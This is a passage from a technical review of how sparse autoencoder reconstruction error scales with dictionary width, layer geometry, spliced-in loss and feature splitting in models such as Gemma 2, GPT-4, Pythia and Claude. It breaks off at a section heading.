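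The researchers suggest that later tokens have higher errors because the residual stream holds more features there, which seems plausible since the model has more context to represent. The first token has by far the lowest normalised reconstruction error. Its activation has an unusually large norm because it serves as an attention sink, which later tokens attend to when no other token is relevant.

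Dictionaries use some of their capacity to represent a token's position in the text. The researchers examined the most frequently active latents in various layer-8 dictionaries by hand, and the top two were always the same. One activates more strongly later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other activates more strongly earlier in the text and is active on about 35%.

### Fitting a law to every layer of Gemma 2

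Zaher and colleagues used 312 dictionaries for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer they fitted the joint law without its floor:

$$\log L = a + b_n \log n + b_k \log k + g \log k \log n$$

The width exponent at a given sparsity $k$ is $b_n + g \log k$, as before, but each layer now has its own four coefficients. The researchers interpolated between dictionaries of different sparsity to get errors at the same $k$. When they left out one dictionary at a time, the interpolation predicted the missing dictionary's error almost exactly.

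In Gemma, the error rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle of the network, dips, and then rises sharply at the final layers. This pattern is the same on web text and Wikipedia articles, and it hardly changes with sparsity. In GPT-2 small, the error falls at the final layers, although the two studies normalise activations differently, which could explain some of the contrast.

The exponents follow a different pattern across layers. At *k* = 50 they are steep near the input, shallow in the middle, steeper again about five-sixths of the way through, and shallow at the end. At layers 5, 12 and 19 of the smaller model they range from −0.23 to −0.12. If these exponents are taken at face value, halving the error takes about 20 times as many latents where the exponent is −0.23 and over 300 times as many where it is −0.12.

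Gao and colleagues measured their GPT-4 scaling law five-sixths of the way through the network, where the Gemma exponents have a local peak. If GPT-4's exponents vary with depth in a similar way, the published law overstates the gains from scaling in the middle layers.

At the first two layers of the 9B model, the dictionaries with 128,000 latents had higher errors than those with 16,000, which is inconsistent with any law of this kind. The two-width comparisons below leave out one or both of these layers.

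### Four measures of shape

Zaher and colleagues propose that the activations at a layer lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the activation space. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The researchers describe each layer's manifold with four numbers, which they estimate from 50,000 activations. They measure reconstruction errors on a separate 50,000.

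Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an activation can move while staying on the surface where the activations lie. The estimate compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. On a two-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 4% further. At the six layers with the most dictionary widths, the intrinsic dimension is roughly 15 to 26, while each activation has 2,304 or 3,584 numbers.

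Multi-scale curvature measures how far the surface bends away from a flat patch. The researchers fit one flat patch to a point's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then compare the share of variation each patch leaves unexplained. The two shares are about equal if the surface is flat, but the larger patch's share is higher if it is curved.

Tangent variation is a second measure of curvature. It compares the tilt of the flat patches at neighbouring points and ranges from 0 if they are parallel to 1 if they are at right angles.

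Heterogeneity is the amount by which the intrinsic dimension varies from place to place within a layer.

All four use ordinary distances between activations. The paper also develops a theory based on how much changing an activation alters the model's predictions, but the researchers didn't compute that version. Some of the measured curvature may therefore be in directions that barely affect the model's output.

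Curvature could cause reconstruction error because the *k* active latents on a token span only a flat region of at most *k* dimensions. A surface with *d* dimensions can bend in up to *d*(*d* + 1)/2 further directions. If the surface has 15 dimensions, a flat region containing it and all its bends can need 15 + 120 = 135 dimensions, far more than 50 active latents can span.

### Does shape predict more than depth does?

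Each geometric measure on its own accounts for most of the variation in the exponent between layers, and curvature accounts for the most. But neighbouring layers are very similar, so any quantity that changes smoothly with depth could appear to explain the exponents. The researchers therefore compared the geometric measures with curves that use only layer depth.

They split each model's layers into four consecutive blocks, fitted the relationship on three blocks and predicted the exponents in the fourth. They also dropped the layers bordering the held-out block. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than using the average exponent, and a negative score means worse than using the average.

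| Predictor of the exponent | 2B, all layers in the fit | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers in the fit | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Tangent variation | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
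| Heterogeneity | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Intrinsic dimension and multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Depth fits the exponents slightly better than intrinsic dimension and curvature together when all layers are included, but it fails on held-out blocks, where the other two still predict the exponents well. Coefficients fitted on the smaller model also explain 92% to 94% of the variation in the larger model's exponents, and those fitted on the larger model explain 97% to 99% in the smaller. Within this family, model size may therefore affect the exponent mainly by changing the geometry.

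Depth is a weak baseline in this test, however. A cubic spline in depth has to extrapolate to a block of layers left out of the fit, which such curves do badly, while the geometric measures come from the held-out layers themselves. A more demanding comparison would use another property measured at each layer, such as the number of directions that carry most of the variation. When the researchers instead tested whether either predictor could explain what the other left unexplained, neither geometry nor depth did.

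Neighbouring layers are similar, so the 68 layers also provide fewer than 68 independent data points. To account for this, the researchers shifted the exponents along the network relative to the geometry and checked whether any shift matched as well as the true alignment. None did, but there are so few possible shifts that the resulting *p*-values, 0.038 and 0.024, are the lowest the test can produce.

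The measures may also not capture curvature at all. If 50,000 points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 30 nearest the centre would extend 69% of the way to the edge and the 200 nearest would extend 76%. Neither neighbourhood would be local, and the two would be almost the same size. Real activations cluster, so their neighbourhoods may be tighter. But the activations could also form many flat pieces, one for each combination of active features, as the linear representation hypothesis implies. A larger neighbourhood would then include more pieces and look curved even though each piece is flat.

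### Synthetic surfaces

In real models, intrinsic dimension and curvature are too closely correlated to separate, so Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. They started with flat sheets, left 13 of them flat, and added random waves to the rest. They drew the sheet's dimension (4 to 16) and the height of the waves independently. On each surface, they trained TopK dictionaries with *k* = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096 latents. They used the same stopping rule at every width, so unequal training budgets can't explain the results.

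The analysis covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, because 32 latents can span both a surface and its bends if it has fewer than seven.

| Share of variation explained | By intrinsic dimension alone | By curvature alone | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at the largest width | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Intrinsic dimension thus mostly determines how fast the error falls, and curvature matters more for how much error remains at 4,096 latents. The dictionaries reconstructed the flat sheets almost perfectly, with normalised errors below 0.00002.

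The near-perfect result on flat sheets is unsurprising, since 32 active latents can easily span a flat sheet of at most 16 dimensions. The artificial data also has no sparse features for a dictionary to find, only one smooth surface at a time. The experiment shows that geometry alone can change a scaling curve, but it can't show how much of the error in Gemma comes from curvature and how much from rare features that have no latent yet.

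### The floors at six layers

Layers 5, 12 and 19 of the smaller Gemma model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the larger have enough dictionary widths for a fit with a floor. Including a floor changes the meaning of the exponents. The table compares the extremes among the smaller model's three layers at *k* = 50. The last three rows follow from the published exponents.

| | Least curved layer | Most curved layer |
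|---|---|---|
| Exponent, fit without a floor | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Exponent, fit with a floor | −0.38 | −0.40 |
| Total error removed by four times the width | 27% | 15% |
| Reducible error removed by four times the width | 41% | 43% |
| Floor's share of the error at 16,000 latents | about a third | almost two thirds |

When the fit includes an error floor, the reducible error falls at nearly the same rate at all three layers. The total error falls more slowly at the curved layer because the floor makes up more of it. Curvature therefore "predicts the exponent" across all 26 layers probably mostly by predicting the size of the floor, as the researchers conclude. In the 9B model, however, the rate seems to vary by layer, and it is slowest at layer 20, which has the highest intrinsic dimension of the three.

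In both models, the layer with the higher intrinsic dimension and curvature always has the higher floor. A random ordering of the floors would match in both models one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call the match suggestive. Any other property that ranks the layers in the same order would explain the floors equally well.

The widest dictionaries matter most for identifying a floor, but they are also the least reliable. Dictionaries with up to 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. If 4 billion tokens were just enough for 16,000 latents and the number of tokens needed grew as $n^{0.65}$, as it did for GPT-4, a million latents would need about 60 billion. Too little training raises the error of the widest dictionaries and flattens the curve, which looks like a floor. The effect may also differ between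 layers if some take longer to converge, as they do in GPT-2 small.

Before fitting, the researchers removed points that no version of the law could produce, such as errors that rise with width. These made up 9% of the points and were mostly at the two largest widths. The law with a floor then did better than three alternative formulas at five of the six layers, but this is a weaker test of the law's form because points that contradicted it had been removed.

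The paper's title calls the floor a "geometric wall", and an appendix argues that part of the error would remain even with infinitely many latents. This can't be right for dictionaries in general, given the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1 and no error. The conclusion is more careful. It describes a residual that extra width reduces only slowly at the sizes researchers can train, and leaves open whether any of it would persist. (Other explanations of the floor don't involve curvature.)

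### Other sizes and families

Later work has barely tested the effect of model size. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* repeats the GPT-4 finding without new data. *Size Doesn't Matter* tests three sizes of Qwen3 at three relative widths, but it measures the benefit of a new way of scoring latents, not how error falls with width. That benefit depended more on the model than on the width, but it did not rise steadily with model size. It was 5.3% for the 1.7B model, 11.7% for the 4B model and 9.2% for the 8B model.

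Public collections of dictionaries now cover more models, though most don't suit this question. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of its dense models has only one dictionary width, 16 times the activation dimension. Two mixture-of-experts models have two widths, but the wider dictionaries also have twice as many active latents, which mixes the effects of width and sparsity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Researchers could at least use these to check whether error and curvature peak at the same depths as in Gemma.

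Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection that Zaher and colleagues used, is probably the best resource for testing the effect of model size. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), it includes dictionaries with 16,000 and 262,000 latents for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. That would give a slope for each model size, but two widths aren't enough to reveal a floor. The dictionaries are also trained with an extra Matryoshka loss, which makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct activations on its own, so their slopes may not be comparable with those from 2024.

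## How much of the model's performance survives when reconstructions replace its activations?

When OpenAI replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from its 16-million-latent dictionary, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the more common measure, the fraction of loss recovered (both figures from Gao et al., 2024). That score is so high because the baseline is a model with the whole layer set to zero, which predicts so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. The compute-equivalent is more informative, but it depends on the scaling law used to convert loss into compute. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.1 corresponds to 38% of the compute under one well-known law and 16% under another.

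### What splicing measures

Researchers replace the subject model's activations with the reconstructions, run the model on text, and measure its cross-entropy loss in nats. This loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave the model with its ordinary loss, so the useful measure is the added loss, which is the loss with reconstructions minus the ordinary loss.

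Gao and colleagues also report the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole prediction with and without the splice. Suppose the intact model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the splice changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The loss rises by 0.223 nats if the first token comes next and falls by 0.182 nats if the second does. The KL divergence is the average of these two changes under the intact model's probabilities, 0.020 nats. If those probabilities are accurate, the average added loss over many tokens is therefore about the same as the average KL divergence. The KL divergence is positive whenever the prediction changes, even when rises and falls in loss cancel out.

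### The link between reconstruction error and added loss

Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the MSE and both the KL divergence and the added loss when they fixed sparsity and varied only the width. This makes the width laws more useful, because a dictionary with a lower MSE also degrades the model's performance predictably less.

Small errors should produce some relation of this kind. If the splice in the example shifts the probabilities by 0.05 instead of 0.10, the KL divergence falls to 0.005, a quarter of its earlier value. Halving the length of the error vector also reduces the squared reconstruction error to a quarter. So if a wider dictionary made smaller errors in the same directions, the KL divergence would be proportional to the MSE, and the slope on log-log axes would be 1. A different slope would mean that the direction of the errors changes with width, towards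 or away from the directions that later layers use.

Gao and colleagues plot the relation but give no exponents. Anthropic's published figures for small models give a rough estimate. Across the three residual-stream dictionaries tabulated earlier, the unrecovered share of the loss grows 3.8-fold while the normalised error grows 2.7-fold, a log-log slope of about 1.35. For the MLP of a one-layer model, the slope is about 1.1. The number of active latents also changes between these runs, so the slopes may differ from those at fixed sparsity.

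The relation between MSE and downstream loss no longer holds when anything other than width changes. Raising *k* well beyond its training value harms downstream loss less than it harms MSE, so the extra error must lie mostly in directions that matter less to later layers. The relation also depends on the autoencoder's design. At 128 active latents and the same MSE, TopK dictionaries add less loss than ReLU, Gated or ProLU dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found this on GPT-2 small and, with less confidence, on GPT-4. Comparing designs by MSE alone would therefore understate TopK's advantage.

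Across layers of GPT-2 small, there is no clear relation between the normalised error and the added loss. For example, the first token of a text has a low normalised error, but at most layers, replacing its activation with the reconstruction harms the prediction made there more than the same replacement does at other positions. The first token acts as an attention sink, which makes its activation over ten times as long as the others. Everything in the activation unrelated to that role may make up only about 1% of its squared length, so a dictionary could miss all the information needed for the current prediction and still have a normalised error of just 1%.

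A single direction can also account for much of the added loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard dictionaries with a version that restores the activations' first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Restoring it cuts the added loss by 44% on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but by at most 11% on the other eight models.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters

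Loss recovered runs from 0% with the activation set to zero to 100% for the untouched, or clean, model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers have computed, including the identity of the current token, so the later layers receive almost no information about the input. Added loss is measured relative to the increase that zeroing causes, so an increase that would be severe for a language model can be a tiny share of that range.

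The compute-equivalent that Gao and colleagues prefer avoids this baseline, but calculating it requires a scaling law for language models. (Their compute law for dictionaries also uses GPT-4's pretraining compute as its unit, but there it measures what a dictionary costs to train, not how good it is.) Jared Kaplan and colleagues' law of 2020 has no floor:

$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L}{L'}\right)^{20}$$

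where *L* is the clean loss, *L′* is the spliced-in loss, and *C* and *C′* are the amounts of compute that produce them.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues' law of 2022 has a floor of 1.69 nats, plus one term that falls as the 0.34 power of the number of parameters and another that falls as the 0.28 power of the number of training tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The split that minimises the loss has parameters growing as $C^{0.45}$ and tokens as $C^{0.55}$, which makes both terms fall as $C^{-0.154}$, since 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.154. Therefore

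$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - 1.69}{L' - 1.69}\right)^{1/0.154}$$

For a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 nats, the first law gives (2.0/2.1)²⁰ = 0.38. The second gives (0.31/0.41)^6.5 = 0.16. The table extends this to an invented model with a clean loss of 2.0 and a loss of 12.0 after zeroing:

| Spliced-in loss | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent, Kaplan | Compute-equivalent, Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
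| 2.02 | 99.8% | 82% | 67% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 38% | 16% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 15% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Even a dictionary that recovers 90% of the loss leaves this model no better than one trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. All the dictionaries worth comparing are within a few percentage points of full recovery.

The published figures for GPT-4 are consistent with this. If its clean loss were 2.0 nats (OpenAI has not published it), a compute-equivalent of 10% would mean an added loss of 0.24 nats under Kaplan's law or 0.13 under Hoffmann's. This added loss is the 1.8% that the reconstruction fails to recover, so zeroing the layer would have to add between 7 and 14 nats, for a total loss of roughly 9 to 16. That range includes 11.5 nats, the loss from guessing evenly among 100,000 possible tokens.

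Even a much wider dictionary might not raise the 10% compute-equivalent by much. At *k* = 32, the joint law for width and sparsity predicts an error of about 0.30 with 16 million latents and 0.20 with infinitely many. If the added loss is proportional to the error, infinite width would cut that loss by a third and raise the compute-equivalent only to about 20% under either law. This estimate extrapolates the joint law far beyond its data, and it assumes that the law's disputed floor is correct and that OpenAI measured the 10% at *k* = 32. Allowing more active latents would help more than widening the dictionary.

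### Which pretraining law?

The two laws disagree by a factor of two or more, so a compute-equivalent means little unless the law behind it is reported. Gao and colleagues don't say which one they used. The law's floor, the loss that more compute can't remove, matters most for models whose loss is already low. Raising Hoffmann's floor from 1.69 to 1.80 while keeping the exponent would reduce the 16% in the example to 7%, because the same added loss would be a larger share of the loss that compute can still remove.

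For small changes in loss, Hoffmann's and Kaplan's laws give the same figure when the clean loss is about 2.5 nats, and above that Kaplan's gives the lower one. Neither law's constants strictly apply to other models, because loss in nats depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

A developer can avoid most of this problem by fitting a law to its own family of models, or by comparing the spliced model directly with smaller ones from the same family. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has the numbers for such a comparison. Four of its subject models belong to the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on the same text with the same tokeniser:

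| Subject model | Clean loss | Added loss | Spliced-in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 4.716 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.112 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.298 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 |

With reconstructions in place of its activations, the 6.9B model does slightly worse than the intact 1.4B model. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller one took about a fifth of the compute. The 6.9B model with reconstructions is therefore equivalent to a model trained with just under 20% of its compute. Kaplan's scaling law gives 21%, and Hoffmann's gives 33%. The direct comparison needs no fitted constants, and anyone can check it. But it measures a slightly different quantity, because a model with the best balance of size and data might reach the same loss with less compute than Pythia-1.4B used.

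In the same figures, the added loss does not follow a steady trend with model size. It more than doubles from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, but is only 0.089 on Llama-3.1-8B.

### What an average can hide

Two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. Suppose a skill matters on one token in a thousand, and the splice raises the loss on those tokens from 0.5 to 5 nats. The model has lost the skill, but its average loss rises by only 0.0045 nats. At a clean loss of 2.0 nats, the spliced model's compute-equivalent is 96% under Kaplan's law and 91% under Hoffmann's. A model actually trained with 4% or 9% less compute would probably still have the skill.

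Replacing activations with reconstructions may especially harm rare skills, because a dictionary is least likely to have latents for rare features. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary captures, for example, dangerous knowledge that the model rarely uses.

Average loss can hide damage concentrated in particular skills or tokens, whether it is reported as raw added loss, loss recovered or equivalent compute. Researchers can look for this damage by also measuring the loss on texts that require a particular skill, or by examining the tokens where the KL divergence is largest. Converting the loss to compute can also mislead readers, because "like a model trained with 10% of the compute" suggests a smaller, undamaged model, while a spliced model is a large one with damage in unknown places.

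### One layer or all of them?

The 10% comes from splicing a single layer. Explaining a whole computation in terms of latents requires replacing activations at many layers, which raises the loss further. If each of 50 layers added 0.02 nats to a clean loss of 2.0 and these increases summed, the total would be 3.0 nats. Under Kaplan's law, replacing one layer would give a compute-equivalent of 82%, and replacing all 50 would give 0.03%. The sum is only a rough estimate, because later dictionaries would also receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

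In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested replacing every MLP output in a model with predictions from transcoders, while the attention layers ran as normal. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that read an MLP layer's input and predict its output through a sparse set of latents. In the cross-layer version they used, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

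On an 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder in the study, with 10 million latents, produced the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers made the test hard by keeping only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Because of this selection, the figure can't be converted into a compute-equivalent, which requires the average loss on ordinary text.

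Researchers can avoid accumulated reconstruction error when they study one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues add the part of each MLP output that the reconstruction misses back in as an error term, so the model's outputs match exactly. These errors appear in the explanation as nodes with no inputs. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens through latents with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. The rest came from the error terms. These percentages measure how much of a particular answer the latents explain. The exact match in outputs is not evidence of the dictionary's quality, because the error terms guarantee it.

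### Fidelity and width in later releases

The 2025 releases confirm that wider dictionaries degrade the model's performance less. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. As the number of latents increased on the 18-layer model, the share of matching predictions rose and the reconstruction error fell at roughly constant sparsity. On Haiku, the error and the number of active latents both fell with more latents in the dictionary.

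| Subject model | Latents in the largest transcoder | Active latents per token | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Haiku's error is almost twice as high despite three times as many latents, which fits the earlier finding that larger subject models need wider dictionaries. The team also trained the larger transcoders for more steps, so the gains with width aren't due to width alone.

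Better predictions did not come with mechanisms more faithful to the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed activations in the original model and in the version with error terms, then compared how the effects spread. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size. The researchers suspect the errors in size come from holding the model's normalisation fixed.

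A LessWrong post, *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, shows a related failure in a toy model that computes logical functions and whose true circuit is known. The transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. It produced the right outputs but misrepresented the circuit, and common sparsity penalties favored this change. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the toy case shows that even a compute-equivalent of 100% wouldn't prove that a dictionary describes how the model works.

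*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for ordinary sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, fidelity improves with more latents and with more active latents. The collection has two standard widths, but at four depths in each of five Gemma 3 models it includes residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents. These four widths are enough to fit a curve of added loss against width, including a loss floor, for each model size.

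McDougall and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders on the residual stream consistently add more loss than those on attention or MLP outputs, although their normalised errors are roughly the same. This is probably because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, while attention and MLP outputs hold only what one layer adds. A normalised error of 10% can therefore add different amounts of loss at different places in the model, even within one layer.

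A few dictionaries were finetuned on a combination of MSE and KL divergence, which trains the latents directly for their effect on predictions. If this works as intended, these dictionaries should add less loss than dictionaries with the same MSE that were trained on MSE alone, so the two groups shouldn't share a curve.

Other papers don't seem to have adopted OpenAI's measure. McDougall and colleagues report added loss without converting it to compute, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the increase in loss from splicing in nats, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still uses loss recovered with the zero baseline. Added loss is the easiest of these measures to reuse. A reader who also has the clean loss can convert it to compute under any pretraining scaling law, while converting a recovered fraction also requires the loss after zeroing.

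## Which features does a dictionary find as it grows, and which does it miss?

Wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. When Templeton and colleagues searched for known concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, a dictionary with *N* live latents was more likely than not to have one for a concept that occurred at least once in about *N* tokens. But some of the latents in a wider dictionary are finer versions of ones that narrower dictionaries already have. On synthetic data with known features that varied widely in frequency, three of four common designs found fewer than a tenth of the features, even with enough latents for all of them.

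### Searching for known concepts in Sonnet

The test used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four families: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Templeton and colleagues picked single-word names that have few other common meanings and range from common to very rare.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked a dictionary for a concept by giving Sonnet a short prompt that names it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater counted a match if an explanation gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. For Feynman, the explanation "mid-20th century physicists" would fail, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely pass.

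The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This overcounts names with a second meaning, such as "lead", and presumably misses names followed by a comma or a full stop.

Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The share of concepts with a latent follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. For each dictionary, the curve crosses 50% at a similar frequency in all four families, slightly below 1/*N*. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by *N*, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

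Take an invented vegetable whose name occurs once in 5 million tokens:

| Latents | Live latents *N* | Approximate frequency for a 50% chance of a match | Expected mentions of the vegetable in *N* tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 0.2 |
| 4.19 million | 2.73 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.5 |
| 33.6 million | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million | 2.3 |

The narrowest dictionary probably has no latent for this vegetable, though the vegetable's name may activate a broader latent for vegetables. The middle dictionary has a somewhat less than even chance of having one, and the widest probably does. The threshold fell only about 11-fold between the narrowest and widest dictionaries because so many latents died.

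A rare concept could also lack a latent because Sonnet barely represents it. The dictionaries' training text resembles Sonnet's, so a concept that is rare in one is probably rare in the other, and the test can't separate the two causes for any single concept. But all three dictionaries were trained on the same model, so Sonnet's knowledge can't explain why the threshold differs between them. Sonnet can list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the widest dictionary.

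How the threshold changes with *N* is probably more reliable than its exact value. A stricter rater or a different way of counting mentions would shift all three curves by a similar factor. That could move the 50% point away from 1/*N*, but the curves would still coincide. The evidence comes from three dictionaries on one layer of one model.

A match also doesn't mean that the latent activates every time the concept appears. Anthropic tried to measure this in July 2024 by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out the relevant passages from 160,000 snippets of text. Latents for rare concepts are the hardest to check. The snippets contained about 20 million tokens but too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent.

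### New latents and finer ones

The narrowest Sonnet dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the widest had eleven. The latents in the wider dictionaries were each more specific than the original, a pattern called feature splitting. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured how common each outcome is. They trained eight ReLU dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Their method, called stitching, copies a latent from a wider dictionary into a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the latent carries information that the narrower dictionary lacks, the error falls. If the narrower dictionary already covers that information,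 the reconstruction includes it twice and the error rises. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and the narrower dictionary already reconstructs it perfectly, an exact copy of the latent adds another 2 and raises the squared error from 0 to 4.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so the researchers sorted them by cosine similarity. They called a latent novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower dictionary, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same work, give the counts for adding each of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary to the dictionary with 768:

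| | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The similarity criterion classifies 43% of the latents as novel, while 59% lower the error when added. The second figure is higher because almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lower the error. The two criteria agree on 80% of latents. Bussmann and Leask's overall figures are about 35% novel and 65% similar.

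All these shares depend on the similarity threshold, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. They chose 0.7 for GPT-2 small because adding a latent less similar than that to the old ones mostly lowers the error, while adding a more similar one mostly raises it. On Gemma 2 2B this change came at 0.4, so the two models' shares aren't directly comparable. Latents below the threshold can still be related to old ones, since two random directions in GPT-2 small typically have a similarity of only about 0.04.

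Training differences alone explain few of the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, so 6% would count as novel.

The share of added latents that capture new information may be higher than 43%. If each of the 768 old latents has at least one counterpart among the 879 reconstruction latents, only 111 of the added latents are finer versions of old ones, and the other 657 are new.

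One novel latent activates on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower dictionary (similarity 0.35) activates on words such as "suggest" and "note". Both dictionaries reconstruct "make sure" worse than other text, but the error increases about twice as much in the narrower one (0.59 against 0.29).

Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower dictionary lowers its error by almost 10%. The wider dictionary's error is 18% lower than the original narrower dictionary's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement when the novel latents are added first. The rest comes from replacing old latents with their finer counterparts, which also reduces the average number of active latents.

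Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary from the novel latents of several widths. They started with the narrowest dictionary and, at each wider one, added only latents whose similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7. The seven dictionaries up to 49,152 latents contain 97,536 latents in total, and the collection kept about 40,000 of them. After its decoder was retrained, the collection had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304 latents. This comparison favours the collection because it has many more active latents. At around 10,000 latents, a collection had 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

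### When a finer latent is a combination

Some splits are simple. The narrowest GPT-2 dictionary has a single latent for weekdays, while the one with 49,152 latents has separate latents for individual days. The single weekday latent is close to the average of the separate ones.

Other latents in the wider dictionaries each resemble several latents from narrower dictionaries. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no information that the six lacked.

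Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents to see how common such combinations are. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Many of the second autoencoder's latents were similar to those of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so combinations account for much of the wide dictionary but not all of it.

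This complicates the Sonnet result, because a narrower dictionary may already represent a concept as a combination of broader latents before a wider one gives it its own latent. The threshold therefore marks when a concept gets a single latent, which can happen well after the dictionary can reconstruct it.

A wider dictionary may make it harder to find a single latent that matches a common concept. Leask and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could predict labels in eight datasets, such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews or the language of a text. Accuracy showed no simple trend across widths from 768 to 98,304 and depended on the dataset. A possible reason is that even a narrow dictionary has a latent for something as common as sentiment, and a wider one may split it into several latents that each cover only some of the cases.

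### Features that may be too rare to find

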